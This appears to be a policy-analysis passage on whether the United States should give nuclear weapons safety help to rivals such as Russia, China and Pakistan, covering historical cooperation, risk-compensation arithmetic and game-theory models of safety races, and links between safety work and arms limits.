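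TOBOS then took the Russian system from the laboratory to the military. At a Defence Ministry research centre in St Petersburg, engineers tested versions for storage sites, road vehicles and trains. The Americans helped with concepts, test sites and troubleshooting, but the Russians kept control of the design. The Defence Ministry directorate that looks after Russia's warheads and the Pentagon's threat reduction agency both took part. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA believes this was the only WSSX project to involve military agencies from both countries. He says the Defence Ministry later used some of the technologies at its facilities.

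This arrangement avoided two of the problems that had blocked American locks for Pakistan. Russian officers did not have to trust a foreign device near their weapons, because their own engineers had built it. The Americans could also comment on the monitoring system without knowing the warhead's layout, since the system monitored a sealed container. However, no outsider has published evidence of how well the equipment has worked in service, and most of those who call TOBOS a success ran it.

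Cooperation was already declining by then. Jerry Freedman, who managed much of it at the US Department of Energy, recalls that by the start of the 2003 budget year, funding and the list of permitted topics were shrinking. Worries about legal liability made contracts harder to approve. Eventually the scientists mainly presented papers to each other at annual meetings, and the agreement lapsed later in the decade.

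### Guidance without a design

Negative guidance, which American scientists used with France in the early 1970s, lets a donor help with a warhead itself. The donor only comments on the recipient's ideas and never hands over a drawing, so officials can claim to have kept their secrets.

A "no" can still be worth a great deal. If every question splits the remaining possibilities in half, $n$ truthful answers can pick one option out of

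$$2^n$$

and twenty answers can pick one out of $2^{20}$, or about a million. Real design questions are never so neat, and an answer rarely eliminates exactly half of the options. But a hint can save a weapons programme years of work on a design that fails, which is why a lawyer might see little difference between guidance and a blueprint.

Under negative guidance, the recipient also reveals information, because it has to describe its ideas before the helper can comment on them. France could accept this with an ally, but Pakistan's generals, who suspected the United States of planning to seize their weapons, could not easily do so. In TOBOS, as in negative guidance, the owner did the engineering and the helper commented on it, but the work concerned a container, so the scientists had far less to disclose.

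### China's laboratories ask for more

The Chinese contacts began in 1982, earlier than most accounts of the lock question suggest, when Harold Agnew, a retired director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home. They also asked for help with permissive action links (PALs). *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

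The legal reason for sharing less with China was weak, because China's 1964 test made it a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition, even though it did not join the treaty until 1992.

Chinese scientists reportedly brought up the subject of locks again after the army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Accounts disagree about whether Washington refused or never decided. Either way, China got no American help with PALs. Los Alamos told the Energy Department in 1994 that Russia might already have provided some, but this was a guess.

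In June 1990 five Americans visited Lop Nur and several other Chinese weapons sites. Three of them worked on foreign intelligence, and the Chinese knew it. When a Chinese delegation came to the American laboratories in February 1994 and asked to see the Nevada test site in return, the Energy Department refused, although Soviet scientists had worked at the site six years earlier.

Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, wanted to build a programme with China like the Russian one. After visiting China in March 1994, he and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on making their weapons reliable and relied on careful handling for safety. The warheads apparently lacked insensitive explosive and "one-point safety", a design standard that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the chemical explosive goes off at a single point. If they were right, China had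 more to gain from advice on warhead safety than Russia did.

The Chinese hosts said they were particularly interested in cooperating on weapons safety and security, and Hecker recommended it to the Energy Department that autumn. The State Department had meanwhile decided to limit the first stage to non-proliferation and nuclear material. Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged most of the visits, had warned Hecker to keep science and official business separate. As a scientist, Hecker could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's weapons, but as an official he would have to go through the military. A group from six American agencies and White House offices supervised the laboratories' contacts with China, which made the scientists' contacts official business.

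A series of workshops started in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The main achievement was a week-long demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998 of how to protect and account for nuclear material. Hecker and his colleagues hoped that successes like this would build enough trust to move on to warheads, but the programme ended before they could test this.

### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. The committee soon began investigating Chinese nuclear espionage as well. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about the W88 submarine missile warhead. In its report, finished in classified form in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the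 most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

The New York Times published a front-page story in March about a breach at Los Alamos. The government fired and then jailed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, but never charged him with spying. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the newspaper later admitted that its coverage fell short of its standards.

Experts at Stanford University disputed the committee's claims, citing factual errors and unwarranted conclusions. But an official panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several American warheads. The panel thought this had probably helped China to "focus down critical paths" in its own designs, and that copying was less likely. Even partial information can help a designer avoid some dead ends,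 as negative guidance does.

The panel also asked the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might be valuable for safety and command and control. Congress had little interest in that. American agencies discouraged contact with China, and the Chinese government ended all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories.

Nobody has shown that the stolen information came from the exchange programme. Hecker makes this point strongly, but he ran Los Alamos for more than a decade and pushed for the programme, so he is defending his own record. He is right that the official subjects were far from warhead design. It is unclear whether the scientists always kept to those subjects, though, and a critic could reasonably worry about this without believing that anyone had handed over a document.

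In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume the work. General Qian Shaojun, who then ran China's weapons research, required a senior American official to state in writing that the past cooperation had been legal and that it had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree that the work had been legal, but not that it had benefited the United States. Qian would not drop that requirement, partly because the Cox report had embarrassed Chinese scientists at home, where people concluded that their famous weapons designers had relied on stolen secrets.

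Later cooperation on nuclear security mostly involved China's civilian institutes. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of his weapons academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and similar tasks, so the United States had offered help with a small part of the academy's work. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes work that Stanford organised outside government between 2014 and 2020. NTI (2026), a Washington non-profit, says strategic competition has derailed official contact on nuclear security, though it helped to host a meeting of American and Chinese experts near Beijing in July 2026.

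### Ding's explanation

Ding argues that technical cooperation matters most when the device is complex. A donor can explain the idea behind a simple device and leave the recipient to build it. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, and discussing it may expose both countries' designs. Scientists who have already worked together can handle this better because they have a way to pass on know-how and have learned the other side's limits.

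| | Little established technical cooperation | Established technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple device** | Soviet Union, 1961–63: the United States shared the idea of a coded lock | No case |
| **Complex device** | China, 1990s, and Pakistan after 2001: the United States withheld modern locks | Russia, from 1994: the United States helped with warhead safety and monitoring |

Complex safety devices are harder to share without a working relationship. American and Soviet weapons scientists had hardly any such relationship in 1962, but one public speech was enough to explain a lock. By the 1990s the best American locks were inside the warhead, and a speech could not have taught Chinese or Pakistani engineers how to fit one.

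RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the Soviet lock episode as evidence that early contact between experts makes later cooperation possible. The Russian case is much stronger evidence. The laboratories had already spent months identifying subjects they could discuss, so the WSSX negotiators needed only a few meetings.

The table has weaknesses, though, because the Russian and Chinese cases involve different devices. TOBOS monitored a container from outside the warhead, and no published account shows that Russia received an American PAL. Washington may have followed one rule throughout, helping with equipment around a warhead but not with the warhead itself. The fences and sensors it gave Pakistan fit that rule too. The dismantlement advice at Sarov is the best evidence against it, because the advice concerned the inside of a weapon.

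Complexity is also partly the donor's choice. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still used mechanical locks, which revealed almost nothing about a warhead. Washington could have offered these when Agnew brought back the Chinese request in 1982. Ding could reply that the principle behind them was already public and that Chinese engineers presumably wanted more. But as far as Hecker describes it, the request was for help with locks in general, and officials turned it down without looking for a simple version to share.

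The other difficulty is deciding what caused what. American and Chinese weapons scientists lacked a working relationship in the late 1990s partly because Washington had stopped them from forming one. If officials restricted both the meetings and the technology because they distrusted China, the lack of cooperation did not cause the refusal to share. The Russian case gives Ding's explanation some support, because Sandia started its joint work while Washington was still deciding. However, the State Department had to approve the seminars.

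### Other explanations

Domestic politics explains the end of the Chinese programme very well. Cooperation with Russia also had opponents in Congress, and in February 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow. But Ames had no connection with the weapons laboratories, so his case gave critics little reason to blame the scientists' exchanges. Domestic politics also explains why Brooks couldn't get his letter, but not the refusal in 1982, when Washington and Beijing were on good terms and both opposed the Soviet Union. Ding's theory explains that refusal better, because the two countries' weapons scientists had barely met.

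The law explains little of why scientists could share more with Russia than with China. Both countries counted as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and American secrecy rules applied to both. Export rules also limited what Russia could get. Russian officials left a meeting of the American and Russian energy ministers believing that the United States would supply fast computers, but the State and Commerce Departments prohibited the sale. American officials treated the law as a reason to refuse China in 1982, yet they found a legal way to work with Russia in 1994.

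A recipient's command system might matter more. Russia already kept missiles ready to launch, so better safety would hardly have led it to raise their readiness. China is thought to have kept its warheads apart from its missiles in the 1990s, as Pakistan did. A good lock might have made either country more comfortable with putting the parts together, and American officials raised this worry about Pakistan. The Soviet Union in 1962 is the exception. Its forces were also at low readiness, and critics in Washington made the same objection, but the Kennedy administration told Moscow about the locks anyway. It offered only an idea, however, so the objection may have carried more weight when the subject was an actual device.

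Russia's weakness in the 1990s is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Washington feared that Russia would lose control of its warheads, and Russian institutes needed money. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, admits that his institute first worked with the Americans out of curiosity and "materialistic interest". Even small contracts helped a great deal. Other Russian participants say that money was not the main motive, but contacts slowed in the early 2000s as Russian finances recovered, which supports Barmakov's account. Hecker expected similar turmoil in China but did not find it. Chinese nuclear institutes were poorly equipped and had been isolated for years, but nobody feared that they were about to collapse.

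Russia was also nearly the equal of the United States. By the time nuclear testing stopped, the United States had carried out 1,054 tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Olga Vorontsova of the institute at Sarov said that early contacts reassured the Russians that neither side had a critical advantage in its designs. Americans could feel the same about Russia, since Russian scientists had little left to learn about building warheads. A Chinese scientist might learn much more from the same conversation. China was also still developing new warheads. On 7 October 1994, the week that Hecker's team was in Mianyang discussing cooperation, China tested the principles of a more advanced design at Lop Nur. Hecker did not know about the test until much later.

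Four cases are not enough to separate these explanations. Only one case combines a complex technology with established cooperation, and in that case the recipient was also unusually weak and open, and nearly the donor's equal. Any of these could explain the outcome. The United States was the donor in all four, so the cases may reflect American habits as much as anything general about rivals.

Russia's work with China would be a useful comparison because the donor is different, but little about it is public. Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began working together in the early 1990s, and a letter from the head of the Chinese academy shows that they were still doing so in 2020. Hecker's review of Russian sources suggests that the two countries concentrated on weapons science and paid less attention to safety and security.

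The Russian case also shows the limits of trust between scientists, who needed their governments' permission to meet. Many of the Americans and Russians became friends, and one participant whose recollections the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) published could not remember either side trying to abuse the other's trust. Their contracts still dwindled in the 2000s, when officials could not agree on liability and funding ran short. Moscow ended most of the remaining work after the break over Crimea, even though the scientists were still on good terms.

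## Does a safer arsenal lead its owner to take more risks?

Help with safety could make a rival's arsenal more dangerous even if no secrets leak. A government that doubts its control over its weapons may store them in pieces, far from their launchers. If better devices remove those doubts, it may assemble the weapons and send them to commanders in the field. This would be risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous.

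The objection has three premises:

1. A state with weak control over its weapons keeps them apart and off alert.
2. Safety assistance removes that reason for caution.
3. The higher readiness that follows adds more danger than the devices remove.

Some of Kennedy's officials feared that good locks on nuclear weapons would make Soviet leaders more willing to put their forces on alert. The political scientist Peter Feaver later raised this problem for new nuclear powers that keep their weapons disassembled, and Lee Feinstein, a former State Department official, had the same concern about Pakistan.

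Someone can accept the first two premises and still favour assistance, because the third is false if the devices make each weapon safe enough to outweigh the increase in readiness.

### How much extra readiness cancels the gain?

Let $r$ be the chance that one ready weapon has a serious accident in a year, and $N$ the number of ready weapons. If $r$ is small, the yearly risk of an accident is close to

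$$R = r \times N$$

Suppose that help cuts $r$ by a share $s$, and that the owner responds by increasing $N$ by a share $g$. The new risk is

$$R' = (1-s)\,r \times (1+g)\,N$$

$R'$ is lower than $R$ only if $(1-s)(1+g)$ is less than 1, which means

$$g < \frac{s}{1-s}$$

If the devices halve the risk per weapon, $s$ is 0.5 and the break-even value of $g$ is 1, so doubling the number of ready weapons would cancel the gain. If the devices remove nine-tenths of the risk per weapon, $s$ is 0.9 and the break-even value is 9, so the owner would need ten times as many ready weapons to cancel it.

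The table starts from a hypothetical arsenal of ten ready weapons, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year. Without help, the arsenal's yearly risk of an accident is 0.10 per cent.

| Ready weapons after the help | Yearly risk if $s$ = 0.5 | Yearly risk if $s$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| 30 | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| 150 | 0.75% | 0.15% |

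The break-even point rises steeply as the devices improve. Analyses of American strong links support a failure rate below one in a thousand. If a recipient's weapons had no comparable protection, one such link would give an $s$ of about 0.999 for the accidents it guards against, and the owner would need a thousand times as many ready weapons to cancel the gain, which no nuclear power could manage.

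Locks are different, because a PAL does nothing to stop a warhead from detonating in a fire. Its $s$ is zero for accidents, so any increase in readiness raises the accident risk. A lock reduces the risk of unauthorised use. Suppose the two risks are equal at first and a lock removes nine-tenths of the second. The total falls by 45 per cent, and the break-even value of $g$ is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.8. An owner who then doubled the number of ready weapons would face more total risk than without the lock. The objection is therefore much stronger against locks given alone than against locks given with devices that prevent accidents.

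The formula also fails for an arsenal with no ready weapons ($N = 0$), because there is no accident risk of this kind to reduce, and assembling the first weapon adds some.

The most important omission is deliberate use. Ready weapons make a surprise attack easier and give a leader less time to think, so higher readiness could be dangerous even if accidents were impossible. But higher readiness could also make deliberate use less likely if it means dispersing the weapons, which makes them harder to destroy. A state that keeps its weapons in a few stores may fear losing them all to a first strike and feel pressure to use them early.

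The formula also leaves out theft. Dispersal puts weapons on roads and in small units with fewer guards, but a lock makes a stolen weapon much less useful to the thief. According to the Times article that Lewis discussed in 2007, many of the government's nuclear experts favoured offering Pakistan locks because they considered its arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. These experts were more concerned about theft than about accidents.

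### Models of rivals who share safety knowledge

In the formula, $g$ is a number that someone has to guess. Game theory can help explain it by treating the owner's response as a choice that depends on what a rival will do.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing to be the first to use a powerful new technology, such as military AI. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance over time. In each period, it can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more capable version gives it a better chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would harm both sides. A state at the top level can deploy without any danger.

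A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Winning the race leaves a state's payoff unchanged, and losing lowers it by $e$, a number between 0 and 1 that the three researchers call enmity. Losing is therefore always better than a disaster, but the larger $e$ is, the more risk a state will accept to avoid losing.

In one of their examples, $e$ is 0.3, one state is ahead at the second level and the other is at the first. The leader can deploy a cautious version with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The table shows what happens as the most capable version becomes safer. The last column, which follows from their example values, is for the safest outcome in which neither state would gain by changing its strategy.

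| Chance that the most capable version causes a disaster | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the cautious version | about 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the cautious version and the laggard waits; if tied, both use the most capable one | about 9% |
| 16% | Both use the most capable version they have | about 17% |
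| 6% | Both use the most capable version they have | about 6% |

Reducing the technology's risk from 21 to 16 per cent makes a disaster about four times as likely, because it leads both states to stop waiting. Once they are using their most capable versions, any further safety improvement reduces the overall risk, since they have no more dangerous option to move to. Even at 6 per cent, though, the race is slightly more dangerous than it was when the danger made both states wait.

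In this model, greater hostility never makes the race safer, but it makes safety improvements more likely to help, because very hostile states are already deploying their most dangerous versions. The public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the warning about risk compensation to rivals who are "not deploying the riskiest technologies". Stafford and colleagues advise researchers and governments to consider holding back small safety advances until they add up to a large one.

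Applied to nuclear weapons, this reasoning distinguishes Russia, whose missiles were already ready to launch, from Pakistan and China, which could have moved much further towards readiness. The comparison is loose, because the model describes a race that ends when someone wins a decisive advantage, and a state that has had the bomb for decades is not in that kind of race.

A related model by Trager and several colleagues suggests that a net increase in danger would be unusual. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, describes the model, in which companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough that everybody shares can leave the products as risky as before, because each company uses the extra safety margin to compete harder. Risk can also rise, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the contest has a particular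 mathematical form, conditions that Modeling Cooperation considers "highly unlikely to apply in practice". When companies already operate near the limit of what they can build, safety improvements always reduce risk, much as they do in the last row of the table.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result by distinguishing two ways safety can improve. They model two firms that can each stop developing a dangerous technology for good. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. It stops when the risk outweighs the gain, so lowering the risk at each stage leads firms to develop the technology further before stopping.

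In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume a safety threshold that rises at a constant speed. Two firms choose how fast to develop, and a disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If the danger above the threshold is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they study. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and if it is high, only pacing is stable.

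Reducing the danger above the threshold encourages racing, but a threshold that rises faster makes pacing easier to sustain, partly because a firm that keeps level with it can still grow quickly and so gives up less by being careful. Even very fast safety progress does not guarantee restraint, because two firms may keep racing if each expects the other to.

This gives a donor a way to choose between kinds of help. Better guards and alarms at a storage site make storage safer without rewarding the owner for taking weapons out, whereas a lock that protects a weapon in the field makes it safer to send weapons there. The United States supplied Pakistan with fences but withheld locks, which fits this reasoning, although law and secrecy explain the choice better than any theory of incentives. Stafford and colleagues similarly propose safety research on less powerful versions of a technology, which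 could tempt states away from the more dangerous ones.

Safety knowledge may also help a weaker state catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models knowledge that makes a state both safer and more capable, and finds that the effect of closing the gap depends on enmity. When enmity is moderate, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard has a usable weapon, it gambles because it expects to lose otherwise, and the danger falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the second case, since participants who were behind in a simplified game showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. Unlike those participants, however, generals answer to other people and have longer to decide.

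The most relevant arms race may not include the donor. Pakistan judges its arsenal against India's, so American help that made Pakistani weapons easier to deploy would have changed the balance between those two countries. A model with only a donor and a recipient would leave out India's response.

In all these models, safety improvements come without conditions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a trade in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. The bargain can hold without a court to enforce it, because the laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing. Cash payments work less well, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was too far ahead to catch. The model leaves out investment in safety, so it shows how sharing knowledge could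 lead the laggard to hold back, but not how much safer the shared knowledge would make anyone.

### What happened in practice

The best-documented example of locks encouraging wider deployment comes from the United States, where the military accepted PALs partly because these locks might let it disperse weapons in a crisis. As the second premise predicts, the locks made a riskier practice more acceptable to the people who had to approve it.

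The order of events gives less support to the objection that a safer arsenal leads its owner to take more risks. American bombs were on allied aircraft in Europe before permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use, existed. Kennedy ordered PALs to bring that practice under control. The US navy still had no such locks on its weapons at sea in 1990. If weak control reliably made a state cautious, we would expect the navy to have kept those weapons ashore.

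American designers also adopted sealed weapons, which increased readiness, more than a decade before Sandia developed its much better safety system.

Doubts about safety have sometimes made a state more careful. The United States ended armed bomber flights after the Thule crash, and Cheney removed a missile from alert bombers in 1990. A safety device could reverse such a decision, since that missile might have stayed on the aircraft if its warhead had been safer.

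The Soviet Union raised its readiness sharply in the later 1960s, a few years after American officials had described their locks. Podvig attributes the increase to a new generation of missiles, an explanation that does not depend on locks, and there is no sign that Soviet planners waited for a lock before they put warheads on their missiles. A critic could still cite the timing as evidence that a safer arsenal leads its owner to take more risks.

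Pakistan's short-range weapons are also a poor test of the objection. A battlefield weapon has to be near the front to be useful, so it probably has to be kept more ready for use than a long-range missile in storage. Pakistan says it built these weapons in response to Indian war plans, and it did so without American locks. But its own coded locks could have had the same effect as American ones. If its generals believe the locks work, they may be more comfortable sending weapons to the front. Nobody has published evidence that separates the effect of the locks from that of the Indian threat.

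Researchers disagree about risk compensation even where they have far more data. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American rules requiring seat belts and other safety equipment in cars had not reduced road deaths overall. People inside cars were more likely to survive a crash, but he estimated that more crashes and more deaths among people outside cars had offset this, which he attributed to riskier driving.

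Leon Robertson, a specialist in injury research, challenged Peltzman's statistical method two years later and argued that a better analysis did not support the offsetting effect. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported that American laws requiring people to wear seat belts had reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others more. Modeling Cooperation holds that greater risk-taking usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it.

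These economists could compare millions of drivers and thousands of deaths a year. A similar statistical test of nuclear readiness is impossible because there have been only nine or ten nuclear powers and no known accidental nuclear explosion. A driver may speed up slightly without noticing, but a government has to order its forces to assemble and move weapons. A donor could therefore discuss that decision with the recipient before supplying a safety device, and satellites might later detect some of the changes.

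### Weapons that come out in a crisis

The most practical reply to the objection is that Pakistan would assemble its weapons in a serious crisis with India whatever locks it had. If so, the choice is whether those assembled weapons have good locks. Lewis worried more about weapons being assembled in a crisis than about attacks on storage sites.

The break-even formula can include crises if $N$ counts the days that weapons spend ready. Suppose a state has 100 weapons and, without help, assembles them for an average of ten days a year, making 1,000 ready weapon-days. With devices that remove nine-tenths of the risk per weapon-day, it could keep the whole arsenal assembled for 100 days a year, or 10,000 weapon-days, before the yearly risk returned to its old level. If the devices led it to keep every weapon assembled all year, the total would be 36,500 weapon-days, and the devices would have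 to remove more than 97 per cent of the risk per weapon-day to leave the state no worse off.

Ten days in a crisis are probably more dangerous than ten quiet days, because crews would be moving weapons by road, in a hurry, perhaps under attack, and with little practice. This strengthens the case for devices, which would help most on the crisis days that the state could not avoid. It also means that a year of calm readiness would add less risk than the number of days suggests.

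The reply assumes that devices would not make a leader quicker to order assembly. A leader who fears that a colonel might use a weapon without orders has a reason to delay assembly until war looks certain, and a good lock weakens that reason. A donor would have to judge whether the leader's decision depended more on his fear of India or his fear of his own officers.

### Devices that cause accidents

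The political scientist Scott Sagan has identified a different problem, which would exist even if the owner kept every weapon at the same readiness. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces, he argued that complicated systems fail in ways their designers don't foresee, and that a safety measure adds parts and connections that can fail too.

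One of his cases took place during the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong signal, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that a war had started. An officer stopped them on the runway.

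Sagan also examined the 1968 crash of a bomber near Thule. The bomber was circling the area partly to watch over the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a broken radar link from a Soviet attack. If one of its bombs had exploded near the base, the United States could have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft at once. To commanders far away, this would have looked like the start of a war, so a flight meant partly to prevent false alarms could have caused one.

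A device that introduces its own failures has a smaller $s$ in the break-even formula than its designers claim, and a bad enough one has a negative $s$. The risk of such failures is greatest when the device's operators did not help to design it. An engineer who does not know why a switch is in a particular place may move it during maintenance, or add a part with the same weakness. Recipients can reduce this risk by building their own devices, as the Russians did with their warhead monitoring system, but a state working alone may repeat mistakes that the Americans made in the 1960s. Donors can describe those mistakes without handing over hardware.

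## Does safety assistance lead to arms limits or replace them?

Safety help can change how a country handles its weapons, and it may also affect whether the country agrees to limit them. Some supporters hope that governments that cooperate on safety will learn to deal with each other and move on to arms limits. Critics fear that giving help implies the arsenal is acceptable and so weakens the pressure to reduce it. There is little historical evidence for either claim. Between Washington and Moscow, talks about limits usually came first and made the safety work easier.

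### From the hotline to the first strategic limits

During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline, which was working by the end of August. It carried typed text because a written message is less likely than a telephone call to be mistranslated or answered hastily.

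In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to keep improving its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. They also agreed to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and to give notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction.

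Eight months later, in May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on their long-range forces, negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One agreement restricted missile defences, and the other froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

The hotline and the 1971 agreement are the best evidence that cooperation against accidents can build habits that lead to arms limits. The United States and the Soviet Union first set up a communications link, then made promises about accidents, and then capped their missiles. Neither the hotline nor the agreement was safety assistance, though, because neither side gave the other devices or advice about its weapons.

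The sequence looks different with the steps before and between these agreements included.

| Date | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | Informal halt to nuclear tests | Limit |
| June 1963 | Hotline agreement | Communication |
| August 1963 | Treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water | Limit |
| November 1969 | SALT begins | Talks on limits |
| September 1971 | Agreement on nuclear accidents | Safety |
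| May 1972 | SALT agreements | Limits |

The superpowers halted nuclear testing and then resumed it before they had a hotline. The halt also began before American officials had told Moscow anything about locks for nuclear weapons. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, recounts that the Soviet Union announced its halt in March 1958, on condition that the United States and Britain did the same. The halt held for nearly three years, while the governments argued about how to verify a permanent ban, and ended when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.

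The 1971 agreement also came out of the negotiations on limits. The SALT delegations had been meeting for nearly two years when they finished it, so it can't have started the talks. As an early success, it may have helped to keep them going while the two sides still disagreed about missiles.

The hotline and the 1963 test ban were agreed only weeks apart, probably because both were responses to the Cuban crisis. The crisis had frightened the two leaders, who then wanted a faster way to talk and a way to slow the arms race. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so the idea did not come from the hotline.

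### Why limits are harder to agree than safety

McDonnell compared the test moratorium with two other cases. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower could fly over the other's territory to check that it was not preparing for war. The Soviet Union rejected it two weeks later. Between 1964 and 1966 the two governments worked out an understanding that kept West Germany from having its own nuclear weapons, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

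McDonnell concludes from these cases that nuclear cooperation between rivals is more likely to last when neither side expects to gain or lose relative to the other, leaders are willing to give up short-term advantages, and cheating is hard to hide. He cites nuclear safety and security agreements as good examples of cooperation in which neither side gains disproportionately. But none of his three cases was about safety, so they do not test that claim directly.

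His conditions plausibly explain why strategic limits came in 1972. In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, so any freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States. Both countries also had reconnaissance satellites, which could count silos without permission and so did much of what Eisenhower had wanted his aircraft to do. These changes would have made a freeze possible whether or not the two governments had first agreed to report accidents.

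By the same reasoning, success with safety may not carry over to limits. Two governments can easily agree to warn each other about a stray missile because neither loses anything by it. If they go on to limit the number of missiles, one of them may lose, and the trust they built through safety work does not change that. McDonnell himself says cooperation usually produces modest results that preserve the existing balance. He also advises negotiators to separate a promising subject from other disputes, which makes an agreement easier to reach but reduces its effect on those disputes.

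### Limits that opened the way to safety work

The WSSX agreement on warhead safety grew out of work on verifying limits on nuclear tests and dates from December 1994, eleven days after START came into force. Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) began a few months after START was signed, and much of its money paid for destroying missiles that the treaty covered.

If safety work built momentum for limits, the effect should have been clearest in the later 1990s, when American and Russian weapons engineers were working together more closely than ever. Yet START II, signed in 1993, never came into force. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and the Moscow Treaty of that year had no inspections of its own. The next detailed treaty, New START, came in 2010, after WSSX had lapsed.

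The United States worked with Russia for over two decades on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and with China for nearly as long, though less extensively, according to *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* by the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation. Security improved in all three countries, partly through their own efforts. No limit on China's arsenal followed, and the arsenal grew from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The work with China mostly involved civilian institutes, so it was a weak test of whether safety contacts can influence the people who decide how many warheads to build.

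The best example of aid leading to limits is Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave up their warheads after Washington promised to help pay for the process. But because that aid was for giving up weapons, the example gives little reason to expect that help with keeping weapons safely would also lead to limits.

### Does help endorse the arsenal?

The objection to helping a new nuclear state starts from the bargain in the NPT, in which most countries promised never to build the bomb, partly in return for a promise by the five recognised powers to pursue disarmament. A country that stays outside the treaty and builds one is supposed to face sanctions, isolation and the loss of nuclear trade. If the United States then sends experts to help keep its weapons safe, the penalty is weaker, and governments that kept their promise may wonder what they gained. A donor that values its access to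 the new arsenal may also stop asking for limits, because the owner could end that access in response.

In the 1990s, officers at American military colleges argued for giving help. *Safety, Security, and Stability* (Collins, Durham-Ruiz et al., 1995), a research paper at the Air Command and Staff College, argued that the United States should end its refusal to help. It considered whether it would be hypocritical to oppose proliferation everywhere while helping particular proliferators, and concluded that the alternatives, a catastrophic accident or a weapon in the hands of terrorists, were worse. It also argued that without help, new nuclear states would have to relearn the lessons of the Cold War and might not be as lucky as the superpowers.

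Collins and colleagues wanted safety help to be part of broader "control regimes" for India, Pakistan and Israel, with measures suited to each country. Some measures concerned training, guards and codes, while others, such as regional test bans, would count as arms limits if governments agreed to them. One aim was to keep each arsenal no larger than its owner's security required. They saw safety help partly as a way to open negotiations, much as supporters of the stepping-stone argument do.

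The proposal was based on the assumption that states with nuclear weapons would keep them. It listed six new nuclear states: India, Pakistan, Israel, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996 the last three had no warheads left. An American policy of helping all six look after their weapons might have made it easier for Ukraine to keep its own. The assumption has held for India, Pakistan and Israel, the three countries studied in detail.

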